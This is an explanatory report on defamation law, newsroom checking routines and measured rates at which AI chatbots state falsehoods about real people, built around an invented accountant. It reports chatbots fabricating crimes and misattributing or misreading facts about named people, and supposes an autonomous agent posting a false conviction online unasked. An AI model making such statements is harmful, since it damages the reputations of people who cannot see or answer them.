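# Applying Editorial Standards of Care to AI Statements About Real People

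## What makes a false statement about a person unlawful, and how does a chatbot produce one?

Defamation law deals with false statements that damage a reputation. News organisations have been subject to it for centuries and have adapted by routinely checking damaging claims, asking the person concerned for a response, having an editor approve the text and correcting mistakes. Chatbots and other systems built on language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) now make statements about real people on a very large scale, mostly without those steps, and some of those people have sued.

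In an invented case, a bakery owner who needs someone to do her accounts asks a chatbot whether an accountant called Orla Tennick has ever been in trouble. The chatbot answers that Tennick pleaded guilty in 2019 to defrauding two clients and served eight months in prison, and it names a local newspaper as its source. None of this is true, but the baker hires somebody else because of it, and Tennick never learns the reason.

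To win a defamation suit in the United States, Tennick would have to prove several things. The usual list comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. The court in *Cohen v. Raedler*, a Virgin Islands case about an accusation of embezzlement, quoted it: a false and defamatory statement about another person, an unprivileged publication to a third party, and fault amounting at least to negligence. (Privilege protects, for example, what people say in court proceedings.)

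For publication, the model jury instructions of the New Jersey Courts require only that the statement reached someone other than the plaintiff, and this one reached the baker. If Tennick had typed the question herself and shown nobody the answer, there would have been no publication.

The statement must also be about her. Here the name identifies her. A statement can identify someone without a name, but courts look for a real connection. The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) was an Alabama police commissioner who sued over an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters. He argued that readers would take "they" in the advertisement to mean the police, and the police to mean him. The Court found the evidence for that link too weak. A chatbot's answer about "the accountant who does the books for the bakery on Elm Street" would meet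 this requirement much more easily.

The harm to Tennick was a lost client, though she would struggle to prove a loss she doesn't know about. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court also counted damaged standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish as harm. Older common law let juries presume damage from publication alone. After *Gertz*, a plaintiff who proves only carelessness must bring evidence of actual injury, at least where the subject is of public concern.

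A statement that someone was convicted of fraud is a factual claim, since court records would confirm or refute it. Vaguer statements are harder to classify. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a sports columnist had suggested that a school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the Ohio courts had dismissed the coach's suit because they classed the column as opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The majority reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because the listener assumes that the speaker knows facts that support the claim. By contrast, the remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin could not be proved false. The test is whether a reasonable reader would take the words to state or imply a provable fact.

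Justice Brennan dissented, though he accepted most of that rule. He thought the columnist had laid out what he knew and then visibly started guessing, and that readers can tell the difference. Both opinions bear on how chatbots hedge. The word "may" does not make "Tennick may have been involved in fraud" safe, since the baker will suppose that something prompted the statement. An answer that disclosed its whole basis, such as one anonymous forum post and no court record, would do better on Brennan's reasoning, though it would still pass on the post's accusation.

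### How much fault

At common law, a publisher was liable for a damaging falsehood however careful he had been. English law still starts from that rule. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes libel in England as a matter of strict liability, which requires no intention, although defences exist. In *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court barred American states from imposing liability without fault, reasoning that a publisher who must guarantee every fact will also hold back true statements that he fears he cannot prove. The ruling covered only statements whose content makes the danger to reputation apparent, such as "convicted of fraud." The Court left open the case of an error that would not have warned a prudent editor, which might include a wrong date or street.

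Above that floor, each state sets its own standard for private individuals. A common choice is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable publisher would take. In August 2026, for example, an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, after the *New York Times* wrongly reported that he was in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting (CBS News, *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears*, 2026). The media commentator Kennedy (2026) notes that Alabama applies negligence to private figures, and thinks the reporter's reliance on one anonymous source could well have struck the jury as negligent.

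Public officials and public figures must prove much more, namely "actual malice". In *Sullivan* the U.S. Supreme Court defined this as knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with ill will. The *Times* had stories in its files that could have exposed the advertisement's errors, but nobody had checked them. The Court held that this was negligence at most. Having the stories on file did not mean that the *Times* "knew" of the errors, because the required state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

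Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read on television a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implicated a deputy sheriff in crime. He had not checked the charge with others who might have known, and he believed he bore no responsibility because he was only quoting. The Louisiana Supreme Court called this reckless. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a plaintiff must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, and that failure to investigate does not by itself prove such doubts. The Court conceded that this test rewards people for not asking. It also said that a claim of good faith would probably fail if, for example, the defendant made the story up, relied wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, or circulated a story so improbable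 that only a reckless person would do so. Justice Fortas, dissenting, would have imposed a duty to check before accusing anyone of a crime.

In 1967 Justice Harlan proposed a middle course between the two tests that comes closer than either to an editor's idea of fault. He suggested that public figures who hold no office should win if they could show "an extreme departure" from the investigating and reporting standards of responsible publishers. A majority of the justices preferred actual malice.

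That remains the law. Quinn's *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* (June 2026) reports that the Court declined a chance to revisit *Sullivan*, over the dissent of Justices Thomas and Gorsuch. In the autumn a federal judge applied *Sullivan* to dismiss President Trump's suit against *The Wall Street Journal* over an article about a letter to Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had called the letter a fake, but the judge, quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026), said that a denial does not oblige journalists to disregard everything else they have learned. Trump has appealed.

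These standards assume a person who had doubts or should have had them, but nobody at the chatbot's developer read the sentence about Tennick before the baker did. Negligence can still apply, because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care in building and running the system. Actual malice is harder to apply, and Binns and Edwards warn of "enormous interpretative difficulties" in any rule that ascribes subjective intention to an AI. The exception for made-up stories rests on the fact that a human fabricator knows what he has done, so it doesn't clearly extend to chatbots, even though they make things up.

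### Who counts as a public figure

Tennick's prospects therefore depend heavily on how a court classifies her. *Gertz* is the leading authority on this too. Some people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone steps into a particular controversy to influence its outcome and becomes a public figure only for that range of issues. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". Elmer Gertz was a lawyer who had published books and held office in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and the Court treated him as a private figure. Tennick would also count as one. According to Kennedy, both sides in the Spears case agreed before trial that the player was a private figure because he was then a walk-on (a team member without an athletic scholarship).

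The justices gave two reasons for the distinction. Public people have mostly chosen their exposure, and they have better access to the media, so they can answer back. The second reason is weaker when the falsehood appears in a private chat, because even a senator with a press office cannot rebut an answer she has never seen.

### How the sentence gets written

A language model is a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer's software has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the numbers to make the right prediction more likely. Further training steers the output towards answers that people rate as helpful. When the baker sends her question, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the text reads "In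 2019, Tennick pleaded", "guilty" becomes a very likely continuation, and this basic process doesn't include checking a court register.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model can reproduce the facts about someone like Richard Nixon accurately because he appears so often in the training text. For a person who seldom appears, the output may be a statistical best guess. This fits badly with defamation law, which protects obscure private people most.

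Many systems now add retrieval. The software searches the web and copies passages from the results into the model's input, and the model generates an answer from the question and the passages. This supplies facts that training did not, but it also creates new ways for an answer to go wrong. A falsehood can enter an answer in four ways.

The best-known way a chatbot produces a false statement about a person is by inventing it. Henderson and colleagues describe how an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that one of them, Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suspect it did so because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. Such answers could include made-up quotations from made-up articles, because real reports of crimes contain quotations and citations. Asking a chatbot about accusations also makes it more likely to produce one. Binns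 and Edwards mention a radio host, Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT linked to an embezzlement that never took place.

Sometimes a chatbot attributes real facts to the wrong person. Binns and Edwards cite Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert to whom an AI system attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist with almost the same name. Retrieval does not prevent this, because a search for a name returns pages about everyone who has it. Human reporters also confuse people, even when they don't share a name. Awful Announcing, a sports media site, reports that the Spears error began when someone mistook him for a team manager.

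A third route is misreading, where the chatbot identifies the right person and events but gets the person's role wrong. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been a whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal, and ChatGPT named him as a guilty party. Accounts of the scandal put Hood's name close to words like "bribery" whatever his role, so a chatbot could easily make this error from either a retrieved page or patterns in its training text. Witnesses, victims and acquitted defendants face the same risk.

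A chatbot can also faithfully repeat a source that is itself wrong. The answer then matches the page exactly, so a check that only compares the two will pass it. Binns and Edwards point out that in English law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. American law gives more protection to someone who repeats a false claim about a public figure, as in St. Amant, but the repetition can still be reckless if there were obvious reasons to doubt the informant.

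### Where the sentence appears

The harm a false statement does depends on where it appears. In a private chat, its only reader may be the user who asked for it, who can ask a follow-up question. The next person to ask may get a different answer. The person it describes usually doesn't see it, and may have no evidence of it unless the user saves the conversation.

A search summary, such as the AI Overview that Google shows above its results, can reach everyone who searches for the name, including people who had no suspicion and wanted only an address. The links that usually appear beside it let careful readers check the text, but they also make it seem more authoritative to readers who don't check. Search engines faced a simpler version of this problem years ago. Binns and Edwards discuss an English case in which automatically assembled snippets put words like "scam" next to the name of a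 training company.

Phone notifications are even shorter. When software condenses a news alert into one line on a locked screen, it may drop words such as "denies" or "cleared of". The reader did not ask a question and may never open the article. If the line appears under a news outlet's name, readers will blame the outlet for a sentence its journalists did not write.

An autonomous agent, a system that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one, can post the statement on a public website, possibly without anyone having requested it or read it first. Anyone can then read it for as long as the page stays up. Search tools can also find the page and feed it to other models. If an agent posted the story of Tennick's conviction, the next chatbot to answer a question about her could cite a real web page for it.

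## What do careful news organisations do before and after they publish a claim about someone?

Suppose the accusation against Orla Tennick had reached a newspaper instead of coming from a chatbot. A former client phones a reporter at the local weekly and says Tennick moved money from the client's business account into her own. The reporter has one source, who may bear a grudge, and an allegation that could end Tennick's career.

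The rules journalists work under depend on the country and the medium. In the United States, the best-known code is the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics*, which is voluntary. Many British newspapers and magazines have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. In Germany, the press council's code, *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), states in its preamble that publishers are responsible for AI-generated material too. British broadcasters must follow the fairness rules in *Section seven* (2021), published by their regulator, Ofcom. The BBC also has its own Editorial Guidelines, and a new edition took effect in September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

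### From the tip to the correction

The reporter must first find out whether anything else supports the story. Under the American code, journalists should verify information before releasing it and use original sources whenever possible, which here means the bank statements. A second client with the same complaint adds little if he heard it from the first. In *Trust is a fragile plant*, an account of fact-checking at *The New Yorker*, department head McIntosh (2025) writes that a source's value depends mostly on what they were in a position to know.

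Anonymous accusations require more caution. The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation* describes an older version of the BBC's policy, under which the director of editorial policy considers whether the source is credible, whether the story matters enough to the public and whether anyone has sought a response. The broadcast must also make clear that the allegation comes from a source and not from the BBC. Corroboration stops false tips, which a chatbot repeating a web page would pass on unchanged. It can take weeks, and it keeps some true stories from being published, because an honest client may have no paperwork.

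At *The New Yorker*, somebody other than the writer then checks each fact in the text. Writers hand over their documents, emails and notes, and the checker compares the draft with them, does more research where needed and talks to the people in the story. Harold Ross, the founding editor, set up the department after a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St Vincent Millay wrongly described her father, a schoolteacher, as a stevedore. In Tennick's case, a checker who opened a court file might find that she had only been a witness in somebody else's fraud trial. ChatGPT made this kind of error about Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower.

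Such checking is expensive. McIntosh says the department has thirty people, almost all full-time. One checker recalled in the Columbia Journalism Review that colleagues spent two months on the files of the writer Neil Sheehan and found nothing to change. A local weekly has no staff to spare for this, so reporters check their own copy and, at best, an editor asks how they know their claims are true.

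He also has to make sure that the Tennick in any record is the accountant. Reporters compare ages, addresses and occupations, and British court reports usually print some of these details so that readers don't blame a namesake. Checking often takes only a phone call or a search of a register. The *New York Times* story about Kai Spears went wrong at this step.

Then the reporter rings Tennick, who might produce a loan agreement that accounts for the transfers. *The New Yorker*'s checkers contact every person and organisation in a story unless they have a good reason not to. McIntosh explains that the person can confirm details, dispute them or add a comment, and that the magazine would rather know if they are angry. Ofcom's rule is that a programme should normally give anyone it accuses of wrongdoing "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". If they decline to appear, the programme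 should make that clear, and should give their explanation if leaving it out would be unfair.

The Editors' Code is weaker on this point. It provides for a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, "when reasonably called for", but has no general rule that reporters must call the person before publishing. Whether the law should compel a reply or an advance warning is a separate dispute. Calling first gives a guilty person time to destroy records, and a rival paper may publish while the reporter waits for Tennick to ring back.

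A newspaper may have good reason not to publish a true claim about someone. The Editors' Code protects private life, but allows exceptions where an editor can demonstrate a public interest, such as exposing crime. Editors who rely on this must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and explain how they reached that decision at the time. The accuracy clause has no such exception. The German code gives more protection to people with a criminal past. A newspaper that returns to an old case should usually leave out the offender's name, and the interest in rehabilitation grows over time. If Tennick really had gone to prison in 2019, a German paper revisiting the case would need a good reason to name her now. This restraint has a drawback for readers like the baker, who might have wanted to know.

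By this stage the reporter may have two clients, a set of bank statements and a denial. These support "two former clients accuse Tennick of taking their money" but not "Tennick stole from clients". The German code requires publishers to mark rumours and unconfirmed reports as such, and the British code requires them to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. McIntosh describes checkers adding an attribution, setting out conflicting accounts or adjusting the tone to leave room for doubt. They typically cut statements that nobody can verify.

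Headlines and teasers need the same care. The Deutscher Presserat (2022) reprimanded Bild.de, a German tabloid's website, for a Facebook teaser that called four men "the arsonists", though they were only suspects and a Spanish court had released them from custody. The Deutscher Presserat (2023) reprimanded the same site for a headline that presented as fact a disputed allegation that the rapper Marteria had choked a former girlfriend. Accurate wording tends to make headlines duller, which hurts publishers that depend on clicks.

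An editor now reads the piece, and for a story like this one a lawyer should as well. They look for meanings the reporter did not intend, because a court will go by what an ordinary reader would understand. This review adds legal fees and perhaps a day's delay, but it also makes somebody answerable for the decision. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes IPSO's position that where newsrooms use AI, "people not technology should make the final decisions". The committee behind the Editors' Code invited views on revising it until April 2026.

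If the story is still wrong, the paper has to correct it. The German code requires the paper to do this promptly, without waiting for a complaint, to make clear to readers that the earlier report was false, and to link the correction to the online article. The British code requires "due prominence" and, where appropriate, an apology. In some American states, a retraction also limits the damages a claimant can recover. The paper loses some of its readers' trust when it publishes a correction, and many people who saw the first version will never see the correction.

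A story can also become misleading later. *The Times* of London named a police officer, Sergeant Gary Flood, as the subject of a corruption inquiry that afterwards cleared him. *Flood v Times Newspapers Ltd*, an account by the law firm Carter-Ruck, distinguishes the article as published before the paper learned he had been cleared from the version it kept online afterwards. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the law protected the original article. The lower courts had already refused to protect the later online version, which the paper had left unchanged. To address the same problem, the German code asks newspapers that reported a conviction still open to appeal to report a final acquittal as well.

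### How English law rewards care

Under American law, how much these steps help a newspaper depends on who sues. If a private person such as Tennick sues, a record of calls and documents helps the newspaper, and McIntosh calls a thorough, good-faith effort "a solid defence". If a public figure sues, the *St. Amant* test can leave a reporter who never asked better off than one who did.

English law gives publishers more reason to ask. The starting point is the House of Lords' *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers Limited and Others* (1999). Albert Reynolds had resigned as Irish prime minister, and he sued over a *Sunday Times* article which, he complained, accused him of deliberately misleading parliament and lying to cabinet colleagues. A jury found the accusation untrue, but found no malice and awarded him nothing, for which the judge substituted one penny. The newspaper argued that honest political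 reporting should be free from liability even when it was wrong. Lord Nicholls, in the leading opinion, refused to create a blanket protection. A court should look at all the circumstances, and he gave ten examples:

1. how serious the allegation is
2. what kind of information it is, and how far it concerns the public
3. who supplied it, and whether they had direct knowledge, a grudge or a payment
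4. what the publisher did to verify it
5. its status, for example whether a respected investigation has already examined it
6. how urgent the story was
7. whether the publisher asked the claimant for comment
8. whether the article gave the gist of the claimant's side
9. its tone, since a paper can raise a question without asserting the answer
10. the circumstances of publication, including the timing

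In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*, the *Sunday Times* lost its claim to protection because it left out Reynolds's side of the story. He had explained himself to the Irish parliament, but the reporter omitted the explanation because he did not believe it. Lord Nicholls accepted that a journalist may disbelieve an explanation and try to refute it, but thought this did not excuse omitting it from an article making serious allegations. He did not make this a rigid rule, and said that an approach to the claimant "will not always be necessary". He required the newspaper to prove that it deserved protection, partly because it knows much more about how the story was prepared. He also warned judges against hindsight and told them to resolve lingering doubts in favour of publication.

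Parliament replaced the Reynolds defence with a statutory one in section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013), in force since January 2014. To use it, a publisher must show that the statement was about a matter of public interest, or was part of a larger statement that was, and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The court must consider all the circumstances and make allowance for editorial judgement. It must ignore a failure to verify the statement if the publisher was reporting accurately and impartially on a dispute involving the claimant. So if Tennick and her client were already fighting in public, the paper could report both sides without first establishing who was right.

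The official commentary on the *Defamation Act 2013* describes section 4 as reflecting the principles of *Reynolds*, but the ten *Reynolds* factors no longer have a formal role. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, Lord Wilson of the UK Supreme Court wrote in *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020) that one or more of the factors may well bear on whether a publisher's belief was reasonable, but that the word "checklist" was best avoided. A newspaper's defence therefore doesn't automatically succeed if it meets all ten factors or fail if it misses one.

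Two recent libel cases show how much a publisher's conduct matters in court. The actor Noel Clarke sued *The Guardian* over eight articles. A judge read the main one as alleging that there were strong grounds to believe he was a serial abuser of women. In *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2025), the High Court dismissed the claim, finding that the truth and public interest defences both succeeded. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court dismisses high-profile libel claim* concludes that judges will examine how a publisher investigated, verified and presented a story. In 2024, the public interest defence failed for the publisher of *The Mail on Sunday* in a libel case that Zoë Harcombe and Malcolm Kendrick brought against it and the paper's health editor. Gill (2024), in *Harcombe and Kendrick vs Associated Newspapers*, highlights the ruling's guidance on how to handle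 replies before publication.

Defending a libel claim is a heavy burden even when the defence succeeds. The Clarke trial lasted six weeks, and Inforrm's *Noel Clarke loses libel claim against the Guardian* (2025) puts the length of the judgment at 1,023 paragraphs. *McNae's*, a law textbook for journalists, advises them never to use the section 4 defence without legal advice.

### Reporting a suspicion in Germany

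German civil courts have developed four conditions for reporting an unproved suspicion about an identifiable person. The publisher must have a minimum of evidence for the suspicion, and more for graver accusations. The report must be balanced, which means presenting the suspicion as unproved, describing the state of any investigation correctly and including known facts in the person's favour. The person must have had a chance to comment. The matter must be important enough for the public to have a legitimate interest in it. A publisher who meets all four conditions has acted lawfully even if the suspicion later proves unfounded.

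Under the Press Code, newspapers should weigh the strength of the suspicion, the gravity of the charge, the stage of the proceedings, and how well known the person is and how much they seek publicity before naming a suspect. A connection between someone's role and the alleged offence is a reason for naming them. Tennick, an accountant accused of taking clients' money, has such a connection, but she is unknown outside her town and nobody has charged her, so a careful German editor might run the story without her name. The code also requires any anonymity to be effective, so the story could not describe her as "the accountant who does the books for the bakery on Elm Street".

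The code is stricter about calling someone guilty. A newspaper may describe a person as the perpetrator if the person has confessed and there is other evidence against them, or if they committed the act in full public view. It may not do so on the word of one or two clients.

### How well the routines work

Ordinary practice is often worse than the good practice described here. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the American journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people who had been sources for stories in 14 US newspapers to check those stories for mistakes. They found errors in 61% of them. His *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), which covered ten newspapers, found that fewer than 2% of articles with factual errors had led to a correction. Both studies are old, sources can be wrong about what counts as an error, and a misspelt name is much less serious than a false claim that someone was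 convicted of a crime. But the findings make it hard to treat printed corrections as a reliable remedy.

Good evidence on damaging errors is harder to find. Press councils publish their rulings, but the totals depend on who complains. In June 2026 the German council dealt with 149 complaints and issued 18 reprimands, according to the Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026). One went to the magazine *Das Neue Blatt* for a November 2025 article announcing a "lightning divorce" between Prince Harry and Meghan. The council found no basis for the details and no sign of any research. A reprimand is the council's most severe sanction, and the publication normally has to print it.

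A large checking staff does not guarantee accuracy either. *Der Spiegel*, the German news magazine, had dozens of people in its research department when it emerged that one of its star reporters had fabricated many of his stories. McIntosh himself cites this as an example of checking that becomes visible only when it fails. A checker who works from a reporter's notes depends on the notes being honest, which is one reason to ring the people in the story as well. McIntosh attributes accuracy to "labour, at scale". Most newsrooms have far less of it than *The New Yorker*, so a fair comparison for a chatbot would include the local weekly, where one reporter may have done all the checking.

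### What each norm presupposes

The newsroom steps rest on working conditions that journalists rarely need to spell out. The table sets them beside the purpose of each norm.

| Norm | Purpose | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborate the allegation | Stops a false or malicious tip | Time; documents or independent witnesses within reach |
| Check the text line by line | Catches inventions, wrong details and misread roles | A fixed text; a record of where each statement came from |
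| Confirm the person's identity | Keeps blame off a namesake or bystander | Details beyond the name |
| Ask the person for comment | Brings out missing facts and the other side | A reachable subject; a publication date that can wait |
| Weigh public interest against privacy | Keeps out true but needless exposure | A known audience; someone able to judge what it needs to know |
| Match the wording to the evidence | Keeps suspicion distinct from guilt | A writer who knows how strong the evidence is; control over headlines and teasers |
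| Have an editor and a lawyer read it | Catches unintended meanings and makes someone answerable | Time; a fixed text; a person with power to stop it |
| Correct and follow up | Repairs the record and reports later acquittals | A lasting text to amend; an audience that will see the correction |

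## How often do AI systems say false things about real people?

AI developers rarely ask the people their models describe to check what the models say, as Scott Maier did when he had newspapers' sources check the stories. Developers instead test models on questions they already have the answers to, which is cheap and makes models easy to compare.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a test of this kind called PersonQA, in which it checks a model's answers to questions about people against publicly available facts. Accuracy is how often the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is how often it presents something false as fact. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for two models released in April 2025. The third column is the remainder, assuming both scores are shares of all questions, as they appear to be.

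| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models store less knowledge. It was less sure why o3 hallucinated twice as often as the older o1, but noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. The last column is consistent with that explanation. A user who wants information may well prefer o3, but for the person being described, a missing answer is usually much less harmful than a false one.

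OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model released in August 2025 that anyone can download, had a hallucination rate of 49.1% on PersonQA, according to lifearchitect (2025) in *The Memo*.

That summer OpenAI also ran a similar test on its own models and two from Anthropic, described in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025). The test turns facts from Wikidata, a public database, into requests for a short biography or a detail such as a birth date, spouse or doctoral adviser. An answer with any wrong detail counts as a hallucination, but a model may decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 hallucinated very rarely, but they declined almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they did answer, the subject was often famous, such as King Constantine II of Greece. Opus 4 declined to write a biography of Sarah Fisher Ames,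 a nineteenth-century sculptor who made busts of Lincoln, while o3 wrote one that OpenAI counted as correct.

These tests mostly ask about harmless details. One question that OpenAI quotes is closer to the baker's. It asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and small-press publisher, although the premise was false. o3 replied that they had not affected it, because Benveniste died in 1990, and then mentioned "the recent claims." A reader would think that someone had accused Benveniste of something, although o3 didn't invent a crime. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and the Claude models declined to answer.

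OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are less useful on this subject because their hallucination sections contain no PersonQA scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on three sets of prompts: typical fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than the model it replaced. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports results only for flagged conversations. Astra was substantially less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make any error in them, and to repeat the one the user had flagged.

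OpenAI warns that these results don't show how often errors occur in normal use, because it picked prompts likely to cause them. The results also combine claims about people with claims about medicines and tax. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always explain its evaluations properly. The models have clearly improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement applies to statements about people.

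### Biographies, claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so it is harder to mark than a question with one right answer. Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to score such texts in *FActScore*. They had models write biographies, split each one into single claims, and calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. "Tennick is an accountant who works for several small firms and went to prison in 2019" would become three claims. If Wikipedia supported only the first two, the sentence would score 67%. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%.

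Developers have since adapted the method. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each biography, then search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. o3 also marked the biographies it had written itself. The table shows the error rates.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
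| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Newer models do not always make fewer errors. OpenAI's chart for the test without search shows an error rate of only 5.6% for GPT-4o, which came out before o3. The gaps between models are much smaller in the chart for the test with search. Elon Musk's xAI also ran FActScore with search, using 500 biography questions, for *Grok 4.1* (2025). The new model's error rate was 2.97%, down from 9.89% for an earlier version, according to VentureBeat.

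An error rate of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds because this method gives every claim the same weight. A wrong graduation year lowers a model's score as much as an invented prison sentence. A biography of Tennick with twenty claims could score 95% even if the one false claim would end her career. The people in the test are also notable enough to have a public record, and Tennick is not.

The method can also miss errors that come from shared names. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) pointed out that a model can combine true facts about two people with the same name into one biography. Each claim passes when checked alone, even though the whole biography matches no real person. Someone checking each claim in the text that confused Jeffery Battle with a terrorist might have found a source for all of them.

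In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a researcher in Sweden, came closer to Maier's approach by testing 29 models on his own life story. He can check their answers more reliably than any database could, but his sample is only one person, an academic with a public record. A developer could extend the idea by asking a few thousand people with ordinary jobs to check what models write about them.

None of these figures is directly comparable to Maier's 61% for newspaper stories, partly because a news story usually contains many more facts than a chatbot's answer. The closest equivalent comes from OpenAI's tests on typical ChatGPT prompts covering all subjects. In the August 2025 results, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained at least one major error, against 22.0% for o3. An AI model graded the answers, and people who rechecked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI examined the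 disagreements and concluded that the AI grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

### News answers and search summaries

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used journalists as judges instead. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists rated about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information.

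A journalist can notice errors that an answer key misses, such as an invented quotation or an accusation reported without the person's denial, and these matter a great deal to a person's reputation. But the 45% figure includes answers with bad citations, which may be entirely true, so it doesn't measure how often the assistants made false statements, let alone damaging ones. The questions were about the news, so the people in the answers tended to be politicians and others with press offices. The journalists tested the assistants in mid-2025, and the underlying models have changed since.

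In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the largest recent study of the feature, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the Overviews into claims and compared each claim with the pages Google cited for it. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Two human annotators rechecked 100 of the verdicts and overturned two.

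The true figure may be lower than 11.0%. The researchers could not read cited posts on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which may have supported some of the claims that looked unsupported. If those posts supported every claim that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the count, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

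Xu and colleagues measured source support, or whether the cited pages state what the answer says. This measure would catch a Google AI Overview that called Brian Hood a culprit rather than a whistleblower, if the Overview cited an accurate article. It would not catch a false accusation that Google copied from an inaccurate page. An unsupported claim can also be true.

The study's results are somewhat reassuring for politicians. In the politics category, about 6% of claims lacked support, and Google showed Overviews for only 7.5% of searches, against 13.7% overall. But the study used trending searches, which many people make, and hardly anyone searches for Orla Tennick. The researchers acknowledge that results may differ for rarer searches. They also found that Google showed an Overview for about 40% of searches that began with "did", as in "did Orla Tennick steal from clients", but for under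 10% of searches that were not questions.

### Why little-known people fare worse

Min and colleagues sorted their biographies by how rare the subject was and found that scores fell steeply for rarer people, as one would expect if models guess about people who seldom appear in their training text.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) turned this into a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had any further training to make them helpful. It also concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. Their result is roughly:

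error rate ≥ share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once − corrections

For example, suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities whose birthdays appear many times, and the other 200 are about 200 different people, once each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. By the same reasoning, if someone asks about another person, drawn in the same way as the people in these statements, there is about a 20% chance that the text never gave that person's birthday. (This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.) The model can then only guess, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. So a model that always answers will be wrong on about 20% of such questions, even if the training text contains no errors and the model has memorised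 all of it.

The formal proof requires far more than a thousand statements, because one of its corrections becomes small only with much more text. Another correction allows for a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The floor also applies only while the model keeps answering, and developers can train models to admit that they don't know.

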